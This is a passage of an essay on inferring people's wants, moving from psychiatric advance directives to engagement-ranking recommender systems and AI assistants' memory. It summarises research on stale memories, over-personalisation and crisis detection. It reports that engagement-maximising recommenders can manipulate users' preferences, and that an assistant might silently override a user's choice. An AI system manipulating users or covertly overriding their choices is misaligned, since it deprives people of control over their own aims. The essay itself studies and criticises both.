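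Suppose Nora has asked in advance to be admitted to hospital if she sleeps less than four hours a night for three nights in a row. When this happens, she still has capacity. She can explain what mania does to her and what hospital would involve, and she says she would rather finish a piece of work first.

Gergel and colleagues describe one proposed model that would let doctors admit Nora anyway, whether or not she has capacity. Other models would give priority to her long-term values, or make the risk of harm the trigger. Defenders of these models can say that she foresaw this situation, and that by the time she loses capacity the harm may already have happened. But she had capacity when she signed and has it now, and a person's earlier decision doesn't take priority over a later one just because it came first.

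Two recent papers on other medical uses of self-binding support Nora's later choice. *Consent in flux* (2026) discusses people who agree to have a brain implant removed at the end of a study and then want to keep it, and argues that those who still have capacity may be drawing on experience they lacked when they agreed. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* (2026) rejects Ulysses contracts for recipients of animal organs, who must follow infection controls afterwards, because the recipients don't expect any period of impaired judgment. Nora does expect such a period, but it may not have begun.

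Most of the British respondents seemed to assume that doctors would use a directive only after they had lost capacity. They were confident that severe illness would make the loss of capacity obvious. That may be true at the height of an episode, but Nora's case arises in the first days of one, when the signs are less clear and treatment might do the most good.

The better rule would let a directive override a refusal once the person has lost capacity, even if she is not yet dangerous. Someone can lose the ability to weigh a decision long before she threatens anyone, so a directive could allow earlier treatment than ordinary law does. While Nora still has capacity, her doctors can show her what she wrote and try to persuade her. This rule will fail some people who still pass a capacity assessment as they head toward a disaster they had asked others to prevent. But without the capacity requirement,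 a person with a psychiatric diagnosis could sign away for months the right to refuse treatment, which other patients keep from day to day.

### Pressure when signing

Relatives or doctors may also press someone to sign a directive. A British respondent with a "very controlling" family feared being bound by one for ever. *A systematic review of the reasons behind self binding directives*, from King's College London, notes that some patients may agree because they have absorbed other people's low opinion of them. The researchers at Ruhr-Universität Bochum recommend drawing up the directive in front of a neutral party. In one Dutch case, the patient had an intellectual disability and the partner did not, and a psychologist thought that the partner and the professionals should check each other's influence.

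A neutral witness can notice that a husband is bullying the patient into signing, but can't change her options. If she expects doctors to detain her at the next relapse whatever she does, she is choosing between detention on her terms and on theirs. Her signature shows that she prefers the first, but not that she wants to be detained. This is a particular concern for Black patients, who face disproportionate coercion in mental health care, as Bipolar UK's *Survey on self binding advance directives* points out. A directive might give them more control over their care, but they also have more reason to sign one defensively. Doctors could ask whether the patient would still want the directive if she could refuse all compulsory treatment.

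### The disability-rights objection

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people equal recognition before the law. The committee that monitors it argued in its General Comment No 1 (2014) that states should abolish involuntary treatment and assessments of mental capacity. On this view, the Dutch system is wrong to let an official declare a woman's refusal invalid because of how her mind is working, even if she asked for this in advance.

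The committee also supports advance planning and thinks people should decide for themselves when their plans take effect. This is hard to combine with a ban on involuntary treatment when the plan is a request for such treatment. If the state always respects what Nora says in a crisis, she can't make the plan she wants, because following that plan would sometimes require the state to act against what she says then.

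Gergel and colleagues argue that their results challenge the committee's position, because many people with bipolar disorder accept that they lose capacity and want others to act on it. The survey shows that a complete ban would take away something many patients want. But it can't show that a patient who signed and now refuses has lost her right to refuse, because a right doesn't depend on how many people would give it up.

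The objection is strongest as a complaint about unequal treatment. Gloeckler and colleagues point out that Dutch law requires a capacity assessment for a psychiatric directive but not for other advance directives. It also lets doctors override an advance refusal of psychiatric treatment when the patient meets the criteria for compulsory care, although advance refusals of other treatment are binding. A Dutch patient's advance request for psychiatric treatment therefore binds her doctors more securely than her advance refusal does. If her earlier decisions have authority because she made them with capacity, requests and refusals should have the same authority. German law comes closer to this for refusals, which bind doctors even when a patient is in hospital against her will, but it has no framework for requests to be treated by force.

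## How recommender systems infer wants from clicks

Unlike Nora, who wrote down what she wanted her doctors to do, people who open a video app have usually told it nothing, so the company uses software called a recommender system to choose what to show them based on what they did before. The system relies on a user model, a representation of what a particular person wants, which it builds from data about her, mostly clicks and viewing times.

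### From a click to a ranking

Suppose Maya scrolls through a social media feed, and the company logs what she does in detail. For example, the signals in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* include how many seconds a user viewed each post, by topic. When she opens the app again, one program picks candidate posts, another predicts what she would do with each, and the software sorts them by score.

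In August 2026 the social network X published the weights its recommender system used to score posts. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that works through the code, X's model makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as how likely the viewer is to like it, reply to it or report it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a post's link counted forty times as much as liking it.

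Suppose the model gives Maya a 10% chance of liking a photograph of a mountain, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. On these three terms the photograph scores

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 − 0.0001 × 234 ≈ 0.077.

For an angry political post the chances are 2%, 5% and 0.05%, which gives

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 5 − 0.0005 × 234 ≈ 0.143.

The system therefore ranks the angry post above the photograph. It may correctly predict that Maya is more likely to reply to the post, but she may reply because it annoys her, and may wish she had never seen it.

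Engineers start to treat Maya's choices as preferences when they go beyond predicting her replies and give replies a positive weight, because they then assume that she should see posts she would reply to. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and no amount of data about her replies can confirm it. The size of a weight is harder to interpret, since X also gives rare actions larger weights so that they affect the score at all.

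Meta's own descriptions of its recommender systems show how easily engagement and value can be treated as the same thing. *Facebook Video AI system* says the software orders videos by predicting which ones "you are most likely to engage with". *Facebook Reels AI system* says the short videos that come first are those the software predicts "will provide more value for you". These are the same only if people engage most with what they value most.

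Maya can click only on what the ranking shows her, and her clicks then become data for the next round of training. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that this loop magnifies small early differences. In the MusicLab experiment, people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but popularity varied widely between identical settings, and a song's quality did not predict it well. Downloads were therefore unreliable evidence of what people preferred, because they partly reflected early luck.

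### Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that this can happen even to a company that only wants its users to be happy, although people often blame it on companies that care more about advertising than about their users. They compare the company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

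Their model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". After each item, system 1 goes straight on to the next with probability p, which they call the content's moreishness. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q, and once it has had enough, it gets nothing from the rest of the session. Until then each item is worth v on average. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. If she visits at all, then on average

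items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first part covers the items she wanted to watch and the second covers those she watched on impulse after she had had enough.

Suppose each item is a one-minute video, W is 1 and v is 1.5. Maya's visits start with q at 0.8 and p at 0, and the company then tries some changes.

| Videos | q | p | Minutes watched | Value to Maya |
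|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |

The second and third rows both show a six-minute visit, so the company can't tell them apart by viewing time, although one change made Maya better off and the other worse off. If p rises above about 0.71, a visit leaves her worse off than staying away, and she stops coming. A company that tracked only her viewing time would see it rise steadily until she deleted the app.

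Moreishness can come from things that also make a video better, such as a science teacher's good jokes. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p. The value to Maya is then highest when p is 0.5, but her viewing time keeps growing until p is about 0.86, where the value has fallen to zero. Pursuing engagement helps her up to a point, but the company can't tell from her viewing time when to stop.

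The model treats what system 2 wants as what the user really wants, an assumption that Infante and colleagues criticised. After a hard day, Maya may think an hour of silly videos is time well spent. The model also optimistically assumes that system 2 correctly foresees how a visit will go, and that the user stays away if it won't be worthwhile. Someone who overestimates her self-control, like the customer who pays for a gym she doesn't use, may keep coming back even though the visits aren't worthwhile.

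### How far ahead a user must look

Users could try to train a recommender by refusing whatever they don't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models when this would be worthwhile for them. In the model, the user's system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation and system 1 decides for how long. The recommender maximises engagement and adjusts to users' behaviour.

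One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her but keep her listening for longer. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer is worth 8. If she accepts the singer every time, she gets 8 at every step. If she refuses, she gets nothing now but 10 at every later step, once the system has adjusted. With γ as the factor by which she discounts each further step, refusing is better if

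10γ/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ),

so γ must be above 0.8. Shirali measures how far ahead she looks by 1/(1 − γ), which must therefore exceed 5 recommendations. In general it must exceed

r_b / (r_b − r_a),

where r_b is the value of what she wants and r_a the value of the tempting alternative. If the singer were worth 9, she would have to look more than ten recommendations ahead, and if the singer were worth 5, only two. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead accepts the tempting item every time, so the system has no reason to offer her anything else.

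This threshold applies when so many other listeners like the singer that people who share this listener's tastes can't change what the system offers by default. If enough people share her tastes, they can change the default without looking so far ahead.

A button for showing disinterest reduces the burden on the woman, because she can click it and still listen to the singer some of the time instead of giving the singer up completely to make her point. If the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, and the effort of clicking is counted as 1, the threshold falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. The less effort the click takes, the lower the threshold. In this example, the button would no longer help if the effort were 4 or more.

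Shirali proves these results but doesn't test them on real users. The proofs assume the system already has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves, so it responds to a refusal at once. A real system might need dozens of refusals, and the woman would then have to look much further ahead. She may also want the singer on Friday evening. Shirali treats her as a different type of user in each session, but a system that applied Monday's refusals to Friday would again infer her wants incorrectly.

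### What users say about engagement rankings

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) to compare its engagement ranking with what users said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

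Twitter users wanted the tweets from the engagement ranking slightly more than those from the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted the engagement ranking's political tweets less than the chronological list's, by 0.18 standard deviations. The engagement ranking's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking.

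The engagement ranking did at least as well overall as a list of accounts people had chosen for themselves, so clicks were some evidence of what people wanted. But the ranking's advantage was tiny, and it did worse on politics, where a reply often signals irritation.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's answers. The resulting lists contained less anger and hostility between political camps. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A reader may be happy with that. Concern for public debate is a reason to change the ranking, but it doesn't show that the reader wants something else.

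This was a snapshot, with only about twenty tweets to choose from for each person, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. Later researchers changed people's feeds while they used them. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), 17,095 people installed a browser extension in the summer of 2024 that could re-rank Facebook, X and Reddit, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five new rankings or to a control group, and found that a ranking could reduce polarization without sacrificing engagement. But the researchers chose the goal of reducing polarization, and a user who enjoys political fights might not share it.

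*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) instead used a questionnaire about people's values to re-rank posts from their own X feeds. The researchers then showed each person the new feed beside the engagement ranking and asked which contained more content reflecting a particular value. This tests whether the software can recognise the value in a post, but not whether the person wants more such posts, since someone who cares deeply about tradition may still open X to read about football.

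### Asking users directly

Companies have begun to combine clicks with surveys. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company asks some users each day, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" When the company's older rules classed a video as a true interest, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on their answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than ten million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%.

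Surveying users respects them more than guessing from their viewing time, because some of them get to say what they think. But most users never see the survey on a given day, so the software has to predict their answers. It then attributes to them statements they never made, as the predictors for unconscious patients do, even though a user like Maya, unlike those patients, can still be asked.

The company also chooses which question to ask users. A man who is trying to give up gambling can truthfully answer that a betting video matches his interests very well. Asking whether he wants to see more like it would get closer to what he wants. Since Meta judged the new model partly by engagement and by how many users stayed, the test doesn't show what the company would do if users' answers favoured a feed they spent less time on.

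### Return visits as evidence

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user's reflective self decides whether to visit a platform, so returning should be better evidence than staying on that the user values it. A 2024 system by Agarwal and colleagues infers what users value from when they return.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) at Meta asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, and ran separate surveys on whether a video matched users' interests and whether it was worth their time. Answers to the question about returning predicted who would come back the next day better than the other two surveys, clicks or likes did.

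That is a success at predicting behaviour, but it doesn't show whether people are glad to come back. If a company wants to help people spend their time well, "Was this video worth your time?" may be the better question, even though the answers predict return visits less well.

Return visits are also a poor measure of how much a visit is worth. In the Maya example, she comes back whether a visit gives her 3 or 0.2, and stops only when it would leave her worse off. If she misjudges her self-control, she may not stop even then. A designer who relies on return visits assumes that her decision to open the app reflects her real preference. This is more plausible than assuming the same about each extra minute, but it is still an assumption, and a company that earns money from visits has a reason to prefer it.

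### Controls that users set

A button labelled "show less" lets a user correct the system directly. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Twitter's 2023 formula gave a high weight to the predicted chance that a user would mark a tweet as "not interested", so a user could improve her feed by spending some time marking tweets this way. The institute thought clearer and more explicit controls would be far better. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* lists blocks and mutes among the behaviour that X's current model uses for its predictions.

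Meta (2022) explained that it usually trains its models to treat an interaction as a positive example and the lack of one as a negative example. Because few people press "show more" or "show less", this method would have predicted almost no interest in either button, and the buttons would hardly have affected anyone's feed. Meta instead used the feedback it had to make predictions for people with similar histories, which may improve their feeds even though they have not asked for any change.

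Groll distinguishes between claims and orders, and when Maya presses "show less", she may mean it as an order about her own feed. If the software only lowers its estimate of her interest, it treats her order as one more piece of evidence, which sixty other predictions can outweigh. Building the control to do what its label describes would respect her more.

*Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets users see how it ranks posts and change the ranking. A user can choose on a calm morning what she wants to see when she is tired, and can change her mind later. The designers still decide which settings exist, and they choose the ranking for people who never open the settings.

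### Limits on changing what people want

All these remedies assume that the user's preferences exist before the system acts on them. But a system that learns to maximise engagement over months can also succeed by changing what people like. If fans of conspiracy videos watch more than fans of gardening videos, the system would raise engagement by turning gardening fans into conspiracy fans, even if no engineer intended it.

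*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that companies predict such changes before they release a system. The method compares how much a user will value the items she picks with how much she would have valued them if her preferences had changed only in ways the designers consider safe. If Maya would come to value her videos at 9 each, but at only 4 without the system's influence, the difference of 5 counts against the system.

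In one set of simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point. One optimized only for the next click did this too, though less strongly. A recommender penalized for causing such shifts avoided the manipulation and still produced engagement.

These users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind happens in practice. Milli and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which the ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about political opponents. People may change their taste in videos more easily than their politics, but the result is a reason not to assume that feeds can fundamentally change anyone.

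Deciding which changes are safe is harder than measuring them. Carroll and colleagues suggest, as one baseline, how a person's preferences would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. By that standard, if a good recommendation gives a woman a lifelong love of opera, the change counts as suspicious. They accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless systems.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, so designers should set limits on it instead of trying to prevent it. They criticise a later rule by Carroll and others, which allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend it. For a feed, it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean, since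 the posts have to appear in some order.

Kanwal and Tran propose, among other limits, that a system may not drive a person's immediate wants too far from her goals and values, and that the person she is at the end must not object too strongly to how she got there. The
second limit is not enough on its own, because a system that changes what someone values can also change whether she regrets it. The man whose parents forced him into a monastery later thanked them for it. Kanwal and Tran therefore want limits on manipulation as well.

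Somebody has to decide how much conflict or regret is too much. If the company decides, it replaces the user's view of acceptable change with its own. Maya could set some of these limits herself, for example by asking the app to tell her when betting videos make up more than a tenth of her feed. She could then ask for fewer, or decide that she likes them.

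## AI assistants that remember their users

A video app relies mostly on Maya's clicks to infer what she wants. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude also has her own words, sometimes from years of conversations. These can give it much more information about her, but it may also apply something she said in January to a request she makes in June.

### From a remark to a reply

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant's memory usually works. A program extracts facts and preferences from past conversations and stores them outside the language model. When the user makes a new request, the program retrieves the notes that seem related, and the model bases its reply on both the notes and the request.

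Suppose Leo mentions in January that he has become a vegetarian, and the program stores a note. In June he asks for a stew recipe. The program finds the note, because stews and diets are related, and the model suggests a bean stew. That saves Leo from repeating himself. But if he has gone back to eating meat, or is cooking for his father, he gets the wrong recipe and may not realise why.

Some notes record instructions, while others are only guesses from what the user has said. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* separates details that users ask ChatGPT to remember from information in their past chats. If someone once said they like Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account when they ask what to have for lunch. A background process that OpenAI calls "Dreaming" also combines information from many conversations without being asked to remember it.

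Anthropic's assistant, Claude, adds topics to its memory during a chat. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users can read, edit or delete the memory files. For example, a user who is wrongly listed as a vegetarian can correct the file. This is an advantage over most recommender systems, whose user models are usually long lists of numbers that nobody could correct by hand.

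Users may have to delete remembered information in more than one place. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. The same information may also remain in a memory summary, other chats, files or connected apps.

### When the old preference wins

A program that looks for notes related to a request may find an old note as easily as a new one. *StaleBench* (2026) tested this with facts about the world that had changed over time. The old and new versions of a fact matched a question about equally well, and the program returned the outdated one 53% of the time.

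Noticing that a note is out of date is even harder when the user never says so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says he enjoys cycling to work every day, then mentions months later that he broke his leg playing basketball. He says nothing about cycling, but an assistant that then plans his commute by bike has failed to infer that he probably can't ride.

Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such cases and tested models on each in three ways: by asking directly whether the old fact still held, by making a request that assumed it did, and by making an ordinary request that depended on the new fact. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. In the simpler cases, it identified 92% of outdated facts when asked directly, but when a request assumed the old fact was still true, it flagged the error only 30% of the time.

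Systems often found the new information but failed to use it. One memory system retrieved the new evidence in more than three quarters of the cases where researchers asked about the old fact or assumed it was still true. But when the system had both new information and an old note that conflicted with it, it marked the note for updating only 3.3% of the time. Chao and colleagues built a system that checks old notes whenever new information arrives, which raised a weak model's score from 8.7% to 68%.

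Some of the answers this test counts as correct are debatable, though. In one example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The assistant is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user may be on holiday. In another, a user with a broken leg requests a maintenance plan for the bike they ride every day. They might still want one for when the leg heals. In cases like these, asking a short question would be better than making either assumption.

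### How often preferences change

Researchers have to follow people over time to find out how common such changes are. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than a million records of what people did on Meta's social media platforms over 30 days. To protect privacy, the records came from 200 artificial users, each built by mixing the histories of about ten real people with similar interests. A language model then added invented details, such as names, messages and calendar entries.

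Nearly 64% of the records were of people scrolling past something. A person may skip a post because she dislikes it, is busy or scrolls fast, so Jiang and colleagues did not infer a preference from a single skip. They gave one point for an explicit action such as a like, and half a point for weaker evidence such as a long look. A lasting preference needed 20 points from explicit actions (20 likes, for example) or 50 from weaker evidence (100 long looks). A short-term interest needed only three points. They chose these thresholds by trying them on their data, and different thresholds would have led them to infer different preferences from the same behaviour.

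They then traced 1,554 cases of a user's interest in a category over time. In 77% of them, the user kept coming back to the category. Interest faded in 13%, grew into something new in 8%, and flared up briefly in 1%.

These figures make preferences look steadier than they probably are. An interest that lasts 30 days may be gone a few months later. Jiang and colleagues also counted only sustained patterns, which leaves out many passing interests. But an interest that fades from someone's feed may still matter to her. She may stop watching videos about Spanish because she has started taking lessons.

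Jiang and colleagues also tested whether assistants stopped relying on a short-term interest once it had expired. The best combination, GPT-5.5 with a running written profile of the user, scored about 80% but still relied on the outdated interest in 25.7% of cases. With Mem0, a commercial product that stores separate facts and retrieves the closest matches, the same model relied on it in 51.4% of cases. Some replies centred on a cruise the user was no longer planning or a hobby they had dropped. Agents that searched the user's files themselves relied on outdated interests in 37% to 40% of cases, so being able to look up the evidence did not ensure that they recognised when it no longer applied.

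OpenAI's *Silnější základ pro paměť ChatGPT* (2026), the Czech version of a June announcement, lists outdated and incorrect memories among the problems a new system is meant to fix. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026.

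Another approach is to let notes expire. In *ClawRec* (Wu, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a user's current task goes from "active" to "cooling" when nothing new supports it, and then to "expired", after which the system ignores it unless fresh evidence revives it. This works well for something like planning a trip but poorly for an allergy, because people with a nut allergy may not mention nuts for years.

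### Remembering too much

Even an accurate, up-to-date memory can make a reply worse. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieved notes unrelated to the question, and that models then gave those notes too much weight. Xiang and colleagues describe a user who likes concise writing and asks for a team report with detailed requirements. The user's general preference for concise writing didn't apply to team reports.

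Memory can also distort answers to factual questions, where users lack the authority they may have over their own preferences. Xiang and colleagues added notes in which the user remembered something false, such as learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. With these notes, the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

In the most useful test, reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model wrote one answer with access to notes about the person and the other without. The researchers also varied how strongly they told the model to use the notes.

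| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it clearly helps | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memory gave at best a slight advantage, and pushing the model to use it made people like the answers less. The researchers picked questions where memory changed the answer substantially, so these results don't describe ordinary use, where memory often makes no difference. People's judgments were also fairly unstable. When ten people repeated some comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

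Automated judges, which developers often use in place of people, favoured the answers with memory substantially more often than the users did. A company that relied on such judges could make its assistant more personal but less welcome to users.

### Guessing at motives

Some researchers want assistants to infer why people act as they do. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has ChatGPT do her homework. An assistant that learns only from this behaviour will offer to do more homework. If it also noticed that she loves the subject and has taken on too many commitments, it could help her protect time to study.

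The system takes screenshots of a person's computer and has a language model describe what the person is doing. A model then groups these observations, including ones from unrelated activities, and suggests motives that would explain them. It repeats this across several days to separate lasting patterns from those of a single afternoon.

In one study, nine participants rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. They thought the inferred motives revealed much more about who they were than statements from an earlier system that stuck closer to observed facts (1.17 against −0.37). They rated the motives as slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), though a difference that small could be chance. In a second study, 12 people rated actions that an assistant proposed for their own tasks. When the assistant had their inferred motives, they rated its proposals as better at meeting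 their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale) and no less immediately useful.

These ratings show that people recognised themselves in the motives, but not that the motives were real. One participant agreed that he or she pursued many commitments without a single clear focus, which a great many people would say of themselves. A better test would be whether a person's friends could pick out her list of motives from someone else's.

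The system detected that one participant, P10, spent time cooking with friends, and inferred that this conflicted with his research and was bad for him. "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" he wondered. He agreed that cooking and research competed for his time, but he didn't think this was a problem.

The screenshots could not show whether P10 should spend less time on research or on his friendships, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The language model added the assumption that research was his real aim. It could as easily have told him that his research was getting in the way of his friendships.

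Another limitation was that the system watched people for only a few days. One participant was on spring break at the time, and she said some of the statements described who she was at that moment but not how she saw herself.

### Comply, remind, ask or refuse

An assistant that knows a user's long-term aims will sometimes get a request that conflicts with them. Suppose Leo told the assistant in January that he was a vegetarian, and later asks for a beef stew recipe. The assistant could give him the recipe, remind him of what he said, ask a question or refuse.

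A request that conflicts with a stored preference is evidence that the preference is out of date. Suppose 14 of every 100 stored preferences have lapsed, roughly the share that faded or flared up briefly in the PersonaMem data. Suppose also (these figures are invented) that half the people whose preference has lapsed make a conflicting request, compared with 5% of those who still hold it. That gives 7 conflicting requests from people who have changed and 4.3 from people who haven't. The chance that a conflicting request reflects a lapsed preference is then 7/11.3, or about 62%, even though most stored preferences are still current.

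Leo asked for a beef stew, so the assistant should simply give him the recipe. He knows that beef is meat and doesn't need a reminder. If he had asked for a stew without saying what kind, his diet would matter. The assistant could then suggest a bean stew and mention that it had assumed he was still a vegetarian, so that he could easily correct it.

A reminder is more useful when the person may have overlooked something. If Leo had said he was saving for a deposit on a flat and then asked the assistant to book an expensive holiday, it could point out that the holiday would use up four months of savings, but it should book it if he still wants to go. It shouldn't mention the flat every time he buys a coffee, because reminders repeated that often would pressure him.

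Asking is best when the right response depends on something the assistant doesn't know. In the homework example, the student may want to learn the material, or she may need to hand in one unimportant exercise before midnight. The assistant can let her choose by asking, "Do you want the answer, or help working it out?" If it instead gives her hints without saying so, it has overridden her choice, even if it has correctly guessed that she wants to become a better programmer.

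Refusing needs a much stronger justification. Under the weighing rule for interference, the assistant must be fairly sure that the choice is a mistake by the user's own standards, and current systems are poor at judging this. PersonaMem-v3 includes a test of whether an assistant can warn people about likely mistakes, such as asking about a train to Newark when their calendar shows a flight from JFK. Jiang and colleagues report accuracy of only 8% to 13%. Many of the errors were missed warnings, not false ones, but software that so rarely handles everyday mistakes like this correctly shouldn't block people's choices about how to live.

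A user may also have asked the assistant in advance to refuse a later request. Leo could tell it in the morning not to help him place bets after ten at night, however he phrases the request. The assistant could reasonably follow this instruction that night and let him cancel it the next day. If he has thought about it and no longer wants the rule, the assistant should drop it, because he made the rule himself.

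OpenAI and Anthropic approach the user's authority over memory somewhat differently. OpenAI says that if a user mentions being vegetarian, ChatGPT's actions should be "consistent with that preference going forward". It also wants memory to "stay current over time", as when a birthday party planned for next Saturday has already happened. These aims may conflict if the user's diet changes, because a diet, unlike a party, has no date that software can use to determine when it is over. Anthropic's announcement puts more weight on users inspecting and correcting the notes themselves. That respects their authority over the record, but it depends on users checking the notes, which most people won't do before asking for something like a recipe.

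### When a user talks about suicide

An assistant should take it seriously when a user says they want to die, whatever it remembers about them. It should ask whether they are safe right now, encourage them to contact someone they trust or a crisis line such as 988 or Samaritans, and keep talking with them. It should also refuse to give any information that could help them hurt themselves. This refusal overrides a current choice, but the justification is the same as for a short delay, and it applies equally to someone the assistant has never talked to before.

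Memory can still help. If a woman once told the assistant that phoning her sister got her through a bad night, reminding her of that may help her more than general advice would. It would be better still if she had asked for the reminder while she was well.

But the assistant may have no record of that night. By default, Anthropic does not store sensitive subjects such as health in Claude's memory. It announced this policy in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). The policy protects people who would be afraid to speak openly if the software kept notes, and Merritt's experience with child protection officials suggests that some people would be. It also means that Claude may start a conversation this week with no memory of a crisis last week.

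If users turn on the storage of sensitive topics, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something about one. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports the journalist David Gewirtz's objection that someone who is struggling may not find it reassuring to see a warning every time they discuss their problem. Telling people what the software keeps is still right, but a notice in the middle of such a conversation could make them stop talking.

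When the assistant does have a user's history, that history can mislead it in both directions. Months of cheerful messages about work and holidays don't show that a woman is exaggerating her distress tonight. The family's argument that a person's past life showed a wish to live was already weak, though they had known her for decades, and an assistant knows only what its user chose to type. An old crisis can also mislead the assistant. If the woman asks for help with a sad song a year later, she may not want every reply to end with the number of a crisis line.

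Assistants already bring up painful subjects unprompted. Jiang and colleagues tested whether assistants could answer ordinary questions without mentioning a private event in the user's life, such as a bereavement or a mental-health diagnosis. Gemini 3.5 Flash revealed private information in 36.6% of its answers when given the user's full history, and in about 6.5% when given a short written profile instead.

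A company might also use software to flag conversations that suggest someone is in danger. Because few conversations involve someone in danger, even a good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 out of a million conversations involve someone in immediate danger, and the software flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 conversations correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about 8% of its alarms would be right, and it would miss 100 conversations in which someone was in danger.

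How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the assistant asks a gentle question and offers a crisis line, 9,990 people get a question they didn't need, and most can answer it in a sentence. If the company instead sends the police to everyone it flags, officers may show up at the homes of those same people, who were in no immediate danger. Some of them may then stop telling the assistant how they feel.
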